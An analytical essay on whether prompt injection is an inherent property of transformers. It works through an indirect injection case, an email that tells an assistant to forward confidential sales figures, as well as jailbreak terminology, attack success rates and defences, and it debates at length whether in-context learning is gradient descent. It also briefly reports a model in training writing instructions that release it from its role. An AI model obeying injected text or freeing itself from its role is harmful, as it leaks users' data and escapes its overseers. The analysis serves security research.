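# Is prompt injection an inherent property of transformer models?

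## The claim and the terms it depends on

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, in which text from a less trusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes the model act against the instructions of the people it should obey. Security researchers have discussed the problem since 2022, and some of them believe nobody can remove it because it follows from how the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, works. In a stronger version of this view, a transformer learns from its prompt by something like the method that trained it, so hostile text in the prompt amounts to retraining the model. Whether that is right depends on a few terms that people use loosely.

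### From an email to the next token

Suppose an assistant can search, read and send a customer's email. The customer asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to find confidential sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, used a case much like this in March 2024 to explain the danger of prompt injection.

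The program around the model first assembles a single text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) go at the top, then the customer's request, then the emails. Role tags usually mark the source of each part. But the tags are also part of the text, and a user can imitate them, as Thomas (2025) showed with a made-up transcript. This text is the context, which is everything the model receives before it produces its next token. A tokenizer then cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The word "forward" gets the same number whether the customer or the stranger wrote it. The model looks up a vector, a list of thousands of values, for each number and incorporates information about the token's position.

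A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The part of each layer that moves information between tokens is attention. From every token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

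Here Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d_k is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. For instance, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the generated tokens form a call to the email tool, the program sends the email.

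Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, point out that this formula "makes no distinction between trusted and untrusted content". They conclude that a stranger's tokens can influence the output just as strongly as the developer's. The observation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone. The formula has no term for nouns and verbs either, yet transformers handle grammar well because training shapes the vectors that go into the formula. Training could also encode each token's source in its vector, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does so reliably. The email case does show that the customer's request and the stranger's command arrive in the same sequence and pass through the same mechanism, so any separation between them has to be learned by the model or added by designers.

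### What counts as prompt injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩: a system prompt s, a user message u, and data segments d, such as retrieved documents and the outputs of tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as information, an aim known as instruction-data separation. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and places the text in u, against the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection a third party places it in d, as the stranger does with the email. In either case, an attacker with an objective O wants the text x that does best:

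$$\sup_{x \in V^k}\ \Pr\left[\,R \text{ achieves } O \mid C \text{ with } x \text{ inserted}\,\right]$$

V^k is the set of all sequences of k tokens, and R is the model's response. The supremum (sup) refers to the best attack that anybody could write. Experiments instead measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieved their goal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible 50-token texts, so no experiment will come near to trying them all.

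A jailbreak is a prompt a user gives a model to get it to break its own safety rules. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaking by its goal and target, but they define prompt injection by how it works, which requires a trusted instruction to override. Willison made nearly the same distinction, defining prompt injection by the combination of trusted and untrusted text. But usage has not settled. Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two standard references, the OWASP list of security risks and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The difference matters for the retraining argument because some of its best evidence comes from jailbreaks.

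Adversarial input is the widest term, covering any input designed to make a model fail, including images with slightly altered pixels. *A2AS* (2025) groups such images with prompt injections as "intrinsic vulnerabilities" of neural networks and observes that, more than twenty years after the first attacks on machine learning, there are still no defences with guarantees. That discouraging record is only a partial guide to prompt injection, because an altered image contains no instruction and does not confuse the model about who is speaking.

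| Case | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes an assistant forward private files | Indirect | No | Yes |
| A customer gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor | Direct | No | Yes |
| A user coaxes forbidden content out of a model that has no system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user overrides a system prompt in order to get forbidden content | Direct | Yes | Yes |
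| A chatbot retrieves a harmless document and obeys a sample prompt in it | Indirect | No | No |
| A coding agent runs a malicious package that contains no instructions to it | No | No | Yes |

The harmless document comes from a real case in 2024. A developer had built a chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's projects, and it answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil. The release notes included a sample prompt that asked for exactly that and was not meant as an attack.

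Malicious code without instructions is harder to classify. In August 2026 Willison reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran hostile code from an archive it had downloaded. A reader objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts such cases in a separate category, malicious data injection, and gives hostile software packages and false financial values as examples.

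In September 2026, OpenAI described an incident in which a model in training condensed its own working notes and added a paragraph of instructions releasing itself from its role. Willison calls this a self-generated prompt injection. It falls outside the definition used above because the model wrote the text itself, rather than a less trusted party. OpenAI observed no change in the model's behaviour.

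A model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its context while its stored weights stay fixed. The effect does not carry over to a new context. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the stored weights of a finished model, and the change affects every later conversation. "Retraining" properly refers to this lasting kind of change.

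### The comparison with SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack. On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might be open to an equivalent, "a prompt-injection attack". Willison later credited this as the first use. The term caught on after 12 September 2022, when Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) for a trick that Riley Goodside had demonstrated the day before, in which text submitted for translation could displace the instruction to translate.

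Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a username, into the text of a command. With the right punctuation in the entry, the database treats the username as finished and executes the rest as a new command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank for the username, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure before inserting the username. Nothing in the username can then become a command, so the protection does not depend on anyone recognising a bad username.

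In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for prompts, with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already accepted separate instruction and input parameters, and that attacks through the input still worked. Separate parameters at the interface evidently do not keep instructions and data separate inside the model. By April 2023 Willison thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on the current architecture. Willison (2025) quoted a passage describing the difficulty: "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

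In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C thinks that comparing the two misleads people who know SQL injection well. A database handles commands and data by different operations, so the parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have as complete a fix. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its powers. This describes well what present models lack, but it leaves open whether a transformer could be built with a boundary between commands and data.

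### The argument in five premises

The retraining argument runs as follows.

1. In-context learning is approximately gradient descent.
2. So any input changes the model's effective weights.
3. So an adversarial input is equivalent to retraining the model.
4. No trained safeguard survives hostile retraining.
5. So the vulnerability is architectural and permanent.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts the weights θ in the direction that most reduces the error L, by θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) hypothesises that attention does something equivalent with the examples in a prompt. The idea soon spread well beyond the research literature, as the sceptical blog post *Gradient descent in activation space* recounts. Among rival accounts, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks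 via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats in-context learning as inference, in which the examples shift the odds among behaviours the model already has and no parameters change, even in effect.

The effective weights of premise 2 can be put in symbols. Write f for the model, x for a request and C for the rest of the context. The premise is then that

$$f_\theta(C, x) \approx f_{\theta+\Delta(C)}(x)$$

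so that a model with context C answers as a model with slightly different weights would answer without it. The difference Δ(C) is the implicit weight update. Nobody stores it anywhere, and it disappears with the context.

Premise 2 is fairly easy to satisfy. Every input changes the model's internal computation, or the output could not depend on it, and some algebra may allow that change to be described as a change of weights. This applies to a shopping list as much as to a hostile email. Premise 1 therefore matters less than its prominence suggests, since the description might still hold even if in-context learning turned out not to be gradient descent.

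The argument depends most on the step to retraining and on the claim about safeguards. On a weak reading, "equivalent to retraining" means that some set of retrained weights would have given the same answer to this request. On a strong reading, it means that anyone who can place text in the context has the same power as someone who can fine-tune the model on data they choose. Premise 4 needs the strong reading. It is plausible because of attackers who have a model's weights and can train for as long as they like, checking the results as they go. An attacker who sends an email gets one stretch of text, which competes with a system prompt and a user's request that, if the argument is right, are also training the model.

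Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, state the first three premises for one kind of attack, in which a user fills the context with many examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. They argue that N such examples induce updates "equivalent to optimizing on the corresponding N harmful samples", an equivalence they derive as a first-order approximation. They do not extend the argument to premise 4. Their defence appends a single example of a refusal, and they explain its success as an update in the opposite direction, so on this account text can also reverse the harmful training. Their attacker is also a user who supplies the whole conversation, so applying the result to a stranger who sends one email would take a further step.

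The conclusion also goes beyond the premises because premise 4 is about trained safeguards. A rule in the email program that blocks unknown recipients is not trained, and hostile text cannot retrain it.

Other arguments for the same conclusion don't depend on a theory of learning. The argument from the shared channel is that prompt injection occurs because a transformer processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states this argument in a single line. Another kind of argument is the impossibility theorem. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in a shared space without any enforced separation. The argument from unverifiable context, based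 on the false values and hostile packages that Kim and colleagues describe, is that a useful agent must act on claims it cannot check.

### "Inherent" and "permanent"

People who call prompt injection inherent may mean that every transformer is vulnerable to it, whatever its weights. A single resistant transformer would refute that claim. They may mean that every model trained by today's methods is vulnerable, in which case a better training method could remove the weakness without changing the architecture. Or they may mean that any agent that acts on text written by others is vulnerable. In that case the weakness isn't specific to transformers, since a human secretary can also be fooled by a forged letter.

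The five-premise argument depends on the claim about every transformer, as does Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's statement that the vulnerability is "an inherent consequence of the transformer architecture's operational principle". In their experiment, 14 variants of attack against one framework for security agents succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts. This is strong evidence about that framework but little evidence about transformers that nobody has trained yet, which the claim also covers. If the argument from unverifiable context is sound, it applies to every agent, and changing the architecture would not help.

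"Permanent" can also mean different things. One meaning is that nobody will ever be able to guarantee zero failures, which is a claim about the supremum in the definition above. A system can have an excellent record and still lack that guarantee. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. If those attempts were independent draws from one pool of attacks, the success rate in that pool would be below about 1 in 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound does not apply to adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and so come from a different pool. Willison accordingly did not treat the 6,000 failures as a guarantee.

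A bolder meaning is that failure rates will not fall. This is a forecast, and measurements over successive models can refute it.

The boldest claim is that nobody can prevent the harm. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the software around the model can do. A translation app tricked into talking like a pirate, Willison's example, hurts nobody, while an assistant that can read private files and send email can do real damage. When Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning put four layers of protection around their agent, including isolation from the host computer and filters on its input and output, all 140 attacks failed. However, the filters targeted patterns from those same attacks, and the two researchers call the protection fragile. Removing a capability is more reliable. If the email tool cannot send to outside addresses, the stranger's command may still take over the summary, but the sales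 figures will not leave by email.

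## Whether language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent

Premise 1 grew out of a finding that an attention layer, with suitable weights and one simplification, gives exactly the same answer as one step of gradient descent. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether models that learned from ordinary text, such as the one behind an email assistant, do anything similar.

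### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplification is to leave out the softmax and use the raw scores, which gives linear attention. For a query q, keys k_i and values v_i, its output is

$$\text{LinearAttn}(q)=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

so doubling the query doubles the output.

Now take a small learning problem. A prompt contains N examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, and the task is to predict the label of a new input. A linear model predicts Wx, and its error on the examples is

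$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If W starts at 0, the prediction for a new input x_q after this step is

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

Linear attention can compute a linear model's prediction after one step of gradient descent from a weight of 0, with the example inputs as keys, their labels as values and the new input as the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* gives weights that make a layer do this. Each token holds an input and its label side by side. The key and query matrices copy the input and drop the label. The value matrix computes the linear model's current error on the example (its prediction minus the label), and a last matrix multiplies the sum by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number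 of examples. When the starting weight is 0, the error is the negative of the label, and the final read-out reverses the sign.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the factor η/N is 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing a weight. It multiplies each example's input by the new input to get the scores 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, then multiplies the scores by the labels and adds them up, giving 0.1 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 3. Both methods calculate 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) × 3, but in a different order.

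The right answer is 6 because each label is twice its input, so one step gets halfway there. A second layer can perform a second step, which moves the implied weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Further layers bring the prediction closer to 6.

Restoring the softmax breaks the match. The scores 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is the weighted average of the two labels, about 3.9. For a new input of 30, the softmax layer outputs 4, while the linear layer outputs 30.

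### What small transformers learn to do

Weights that carry out gradient descent may exist without training finding them. To test whether training does find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new hidden rule. They compared the layer with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned. On 10,000 new problems, the two made almost identical predictions, and those predictions changed in almost the same way when the query changed slightly. They also performed equally well on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones.

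Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved part of this. They showed that the lowest training error a single linear layer can reach on such problems belongs to a layer that takes one preconditioned step,

$$w\leftarrow w-A\,\nabla R(w)$$

where R is the error on the examples and the matrix A replaces the learning rate, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. The best A depends on how the inputs are spread, and it shortens the step when examples are few. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the result is von Oswald's construction up to a scale factor. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reaches a similar result for one layer of linear attention. For deeper stacks Ahn and colleagues could prove less. Certain points where training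 might come to rest correspond to several preconditioned steps, but the proof does not establish that these points are the best available.

Trained models match gradient descent less closely as they become more realistic. With two or five layers, they did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues accounted for this with a variant of gradient descent they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. For the five-layer model, GD++ has ten extra adjustable parameters, so a good fit is less impressive. But it has some independent support, because the analysis by Ahn and colleagues leads to the same variant in a special case. The match was also worse with softmax attention.

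*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers of standard softmax transformers of up to 16 layers with those of several textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which solves for the weights directly and penalises large ones. With eight or more layers, the answers matched those of ordinary least squares, which finds the exact best fit.

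This could mean that deeper models use a method other than gradient descent, or that they run gradient descent for more steps. Gradient descent that starts from zero also reaches the least-squares answer after enough steps, so the models' answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. The team therefore trained probes, which are small models that try to predict a quantity from the transformer's internal vectors. The probes began to recover the sum of inputs times labels at about layer 7, and the fitted weights at about layer 12. This is good evidence that these models use some orderly learning procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure is gradient descent, because direct methods need the same sum. Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out a direct method step by step, so existence proofs are available for both kinds of method.

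Tokens in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so the model's representation of an early example never reflects a later one, no matter how many layers the model has. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), theorists who studied this case found that it corresponds to online gradient descent, which updates after each example. The step size never shrinks, so the method isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution.

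### The extension to GPT

All of these models trained on regression problems and nothing else. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the much bolder claim that language models trained on ordinary text do the same. They too dropped the softmax. They then split the attention output into a part that comes from the question and a part that comes from the examples:

$$F(q)\approx(W_{ZSL}+\Delta W_{ICL})\,q,\qquad \Delta W_{ICL}=\sum_i (W_V x'_i)\otimes(W_K x'_i)$$

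W_ZSL is the matrix attention would apply without examples, x′_i is the vector of an example token, W_V and W_K are the value and key matrices, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors into a matrix. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, the weight change has the same form, Σ e_i ⊗ x_i, where e_i is the error signal for training input x_i. Dai and colleagues therefore call the attention values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

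The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it shows less than these names suggest. In gradient descent, e_i measures the model's error. Here the value vector replaces e_i, and the derivation doesn't require that vector to be an error. The same rewriting works for any weights, including random ones. In von Oswald's construction, the values are errors because the researchers chose the weights to make them errors.

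The case that GPT learns from a prompt by gradient descent therefore rests on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, most of them about sentiment. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on the same examples in the same order, in a single pass that changed only the key and value matrices.

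| What they compared | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights to those of the fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the model before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

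On the last three measures, identical behaviour would score 1. The results beat their baselines, but 0.2 is a long way from 1.

The accuracy figures also count against the claim. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5 per cent right with no examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with the examples in its prompt. If prompting were a form of fine-tuning, it should not do so much better. The first row of the table also needs to be compared with the prompted model's overall accuracy. On SST2, the prompted model got right 91.8 per cent of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected, which is about its accuracy on all reviews. On CB, a set of inference questions, it got right 87.5 per cent of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected and 57.1 per cent of all questions, so there may be some real overlap, though CB had only 56 test items.

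Dai and colleagues offered further support based on momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent that averages each step with earlier ones. When they built an analogue of momentum into attention, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But the change also makes a model favour recent text, which, as they note, is known to help language models anyway.

### Objections from pretrained models

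Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these measurements and added a baseline that Dai's team had left out, a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. On the attention-output measure, this model scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five tasks. One would expect this result if the similarity came from the shared algebra and had little to do with learning. On a corrected version of the attention-weight measure, the trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks, so the baseline does not account for all of the similarity.

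Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the attention-output measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each vector to length 1 before subtracting the no-example vector from it, which leaves a common component in both differences. Deutch and colleagues calculated that, with this scaling, two unrelated random changes score 0.25 if they are large enough, which is more than either model's average in the table. Without the scaling, their average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

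A more basic difficulty is that gradient descent uses information that is unavailable in a single forward pass. It computes the error at the final output and passes it backwards, so the change to each layer depends on all the layers after it. In a prompted model, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers before it. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. The similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. This is the strongest objection to Dai's version of the claim, because it follows from the order of computation and does not depend on how similarity is measured.

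That objection doesn't apply to von Oswald's version, where gradient descent trains a small regression model that exists only implicitly in the transformer's activations. This model's gradient is simple enough for one layer to compute. In Dai's version, gradient descent trains the transformer itself. Language models could do the first without doing the second, and only the second would amount to retraining the language model, which the retraining argument depends on.

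In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the existence of weights that implement gradient descent is weak evidence that a pretrained language model's weights do so. Their objections to the construction vary in strength. One of the weaker ones is that, at the size of Meta's open language model LLaMa, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, while far fewer are zero in the real model. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, only the products of the matrices matter, so the construction has many equivalent versions, most of which have few zeros.

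They also ask how fixed weights could supply the factor η/N, which changes with the number of examples. Softmax might supply it, since it divides by a total that grows with each added example. Evidence from GPT-J, an open model with published training checkpoints, is harder to reconcile with the gradient descent account. Its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing, so the ability does not need one special setting of the weights.

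Another objection is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, while a gradient step on the average error ignores it. Suppose the second example above had the label 6. A step on both examples together gives a weight of 1.4 in either order, but updating after each example gives 1.32 in one order and 1.28 in the other. The objection therefore rules out only the averaged form. Deutch and colleagues make the same reply, noting that Dai's fine-tuning was sequential. Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by testing sequential methods. Over ten orderings of eight examples, the outputs of LLaMa-7B varied more than those of copies fine-tuned sequentially, so the remaining difference is one of degree.

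In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The predictions agreed more between two prompts with the same examples in a different order than between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. On the news task, the fine-tuned model scored 42 per cent with eight examples and needed hundreds more to approach what prompting achieved with a few. However, the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the data and overfitted, whereas the construction allows roughly one step per layer. The experiment is strong evidence that learning from a prompt is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not rule out a few implicit steps of gradient descent on some hidden sub-model. Shen and colleagues say they could not search all the places where such a sub-model might be.

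### Newer tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has brought the theory closer to real architectures but has not settled what pretrained models do. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which compares examples using a non-linear measure of similarity. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) shows that the effect of context can be rewritten exactly as a change in weights, and even as gradient steps on a complex objective. But this result is a mathematical identity about what context does, and it is relevant to premise 2.

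*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) reports the most direct new test. Kaneko and Baldwin constructed attention weights that imitate policy gradient, a training method that makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. They also showed models eight earlier answers to a question, each with a score, and asked for a better one. In five open models, high-scoring answers gained more probability than low-scoring ones. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.74 on reading and mathematics tasks, and near zero when they shuffled the scores. Fine-tuning on the same scored answers shifted the outputs in a similar direction.

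The shuffling shows that the models use the scores, but it reveals little about how they use them, because the prompt ended with an instruction to produce a higher-scoring answer, and a model that simply followed the instruction would show the same pattern. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that the size of the shift fell as 1/N, as their formula predicts. Softmax attention divides a total weight of 1 among the examples, which would tend to cause such a fall with or without gradient descent. Kaneko and Baldwin call the theorem "an existence result" and do not claim that pretrained models use their construction.

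*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) treats context and weights as two places to store the same data, and measures how much each helps a model predict held-out data. In 32 comparisons with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the paper's statistical test correctly picked the better of the two in 61,948 of 64,000 streams of queries. This points to a gap between reading and training, because neither would be better if reading the data and fine-tuning on them were the same procedure. Chlon and Huang describe both the gradient account and its Bayesian rival as accounts of "stylised models". The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still calls one gradient step per layer a debated hypothesis.

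### The rival accounts

*Context Collapse* (2026) sets gradient descent beside the best-known alternative, implicit Bayesian inference, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022. Here the examples shift the odds among tasks that the model acquired in pretraining:

$$p(y\mid C,x)=\sum_t p(y\mid t,x)\,p(t\mid C)$$

In this formula t runs over the possible tasks, C is the set of examples, x the new input and y the answer. With the translated words as examples, "translate into French" becomes by far the most likely task, and the model produces the answer from knowledge it already has.

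The two accounts can give the same answer, which is one reason the dispute has lasted. In the regression example, a Bayesian learner that expects noisy labels and weights near zero would estimate the weight as 10/(5 + λ), where λ is the noise variance divided by the variance it expects in the weights. With λ = 5, the estimate is 1 and the prediction is 3, the same as after one gradient step. Repeating both examples, so that the prompt holds four, would distinguish the accounts. The average error stays the same, so one gradient step still gives a weight of 1. The Bayesian learner counts the repeats as new evidence, so its estimate rises to 20/15, or about 1.33.

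Akyürek and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by adding different amounts of noise to the labels. At every noise level, their large models came closest to the Bayes-optimal answer. A model that took one fixed gradient step would not adjust to the noise in this way, but one that took more steps or used preconditioning might.

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that examples with random labels also improve performance. This fits the Bayesian account well, since even wrong labels show what kind of task it is and which answers are allowed. Chlon and Huang show that examples that carry no information about the question can help only by correcting the model's prior expectations about the output, and they derive an upper limit on that help. Fine-tuning on random labels could also teach the permitted answers, so Min and colleagues' result does not refute the gradient descent account. Consistently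 wrong labels would be a better test, because a gradient learner should pick up the false rule, while a learner that only recognises familiar tasks should keep to the rule it already knows.

Olsson and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for in-context learning and identified induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict whatever came after it. If these heads drive in-context learning, disabling a few of them should remove most of the ability, and models should do best when the prompt contains something close to the answer. In the regression example, a mechanism that copied the label of the nearest input would answer 4. Akyürek's transformers did not behave like that. Their predictions matched least squares much more closely than they matched predictors that average the nearest examples. But regression is a poor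 test of a mechanism proposed for language.

Copying and gradient descent may also work together. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model with each input and its label in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. The model reached the accuracy of one gradient step only after its first layer appeared to learn to copy neighbouring tokens together. They suggest that induction heads might be a special case of their gradient-descent mechanism.

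The last rival explanation is the task vector, proposed in 2023 by Hendel et al. and by Todd et al. As Deutch et al. describe it, the model compresses the examples into a single vector that steers it towards the task. Inserting that vector into a run with no examples should then produce the same behaviour. Under the simplest gradient construction, this should not work, because the information stays spread over the example tokens and the layer recombines it for each query. A deeper model that first computed the weight and then applied it would fit both accounts.

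Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe different things. Bayesian inference describes which answer a model should give, and induction heads and task vectors are mechanisms that might produce it. Gradient descent is a proposed procedure that such mechanisms might carry out to reach the answer, and the evidence for it is weakest in models trained on language.

### Premise 1 in deployed models

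For deployed language models, premise 1 is unproven in its modest form and probably false in the form the retraining argument needs. These models may run some gradient-like procedure on a small implicit model when given a list of labelled examples. No experiment has shown that they perform gradient descent on themselves, and a forward pass lacks the backward flow of information this would require. Kaneko and Baldwin tested commercial systems, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but could observe only their answers, not how the models produced them.

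Nearly all of these experiments also used examples with labels or scores, which define an error that a learner could reduce. Attackers rarely need such examples. The stranger's email, for instance, contains a command and no examples. Shen and colleagues mention a related case, in which adding "Think step by step" to a prompt improves answers even though it is hard to see what training data the phrase supplies.

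Under von Oswald's hypothesis, the text itself could serve as training data, with each token as the label for the tokens before it. But gradient descent on the words of a command would make the model more likely to write similar commands, which would not by itself make it carry them out.

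## How a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights, and how that differs from retraining

Premise 2 of the retraining argument is that any input changes a model's effective weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that any prompt affects a transformer block exactly as a small change in the block's weights would. They gave a formula for that change, without assuming that the model learns by gradient descent. Their theorem supports premise 2 almost completely but gives little support to premise 3, which equates the change with retraining.

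### The rank-1 update

In a transformer block, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W. A(x) is the output of attention at token x when the model sees x alone, and A(C, x) is the output when a context C comes first. The difference, δA = A(C, x) − A(x), is everything the context contributes at that point.

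With the context present, the MLP's first step computes W A(C, x). To get the same result without the context, one has to change W by some ΔW such that

$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x)=W\,A(C,x),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta W\,A(x)=W\,\delta A$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues take the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

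Multiplying this matrix by A(x) gives W δA, as required, because the factor A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as before and gives the same output. The only condition is that A(x) is not zero.

The matrix ΔW has rank 1, which means that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2). Then δA = (0, 2), ‖A(x)‖² = 1, and

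$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), exactly as the context did. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because the update has no effect on any vector at right angles to A(x). Even so, Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that rank-1 changes like this one, when stored, can rewrite individual facts in a language model.

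In most transformers, the output of attention also bypasses the MLP and is added to the MLP's output. This gives the context a second route through the block, so a second correction, δA, must be added to the bias, a fixed vector that the block adds at the end. With both corrections, the first block's output matches its output with the context present, so the second block receives the right input. The same argument applies to each later block in turn.

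The theorem also covers removing only part of the context. In the email example, one can remove the stranger's message and keep the developer's instructions and the customer's request. A(x) is then the output of attention with the remaining text, so the weight update that replaces the email depends partly on the developer's instructions. The same formula applies if one instead removes the developer's instructions and expresses them as a change of weights.

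### Checks on working models

Dherin and colleagues first checked the algebra on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. They gave the original model a context, withheld it from a patched copy, and compared the outputs of their blocks. Over 100 test problems, the outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Since the theorem is exact, this mainly confirms that rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer.

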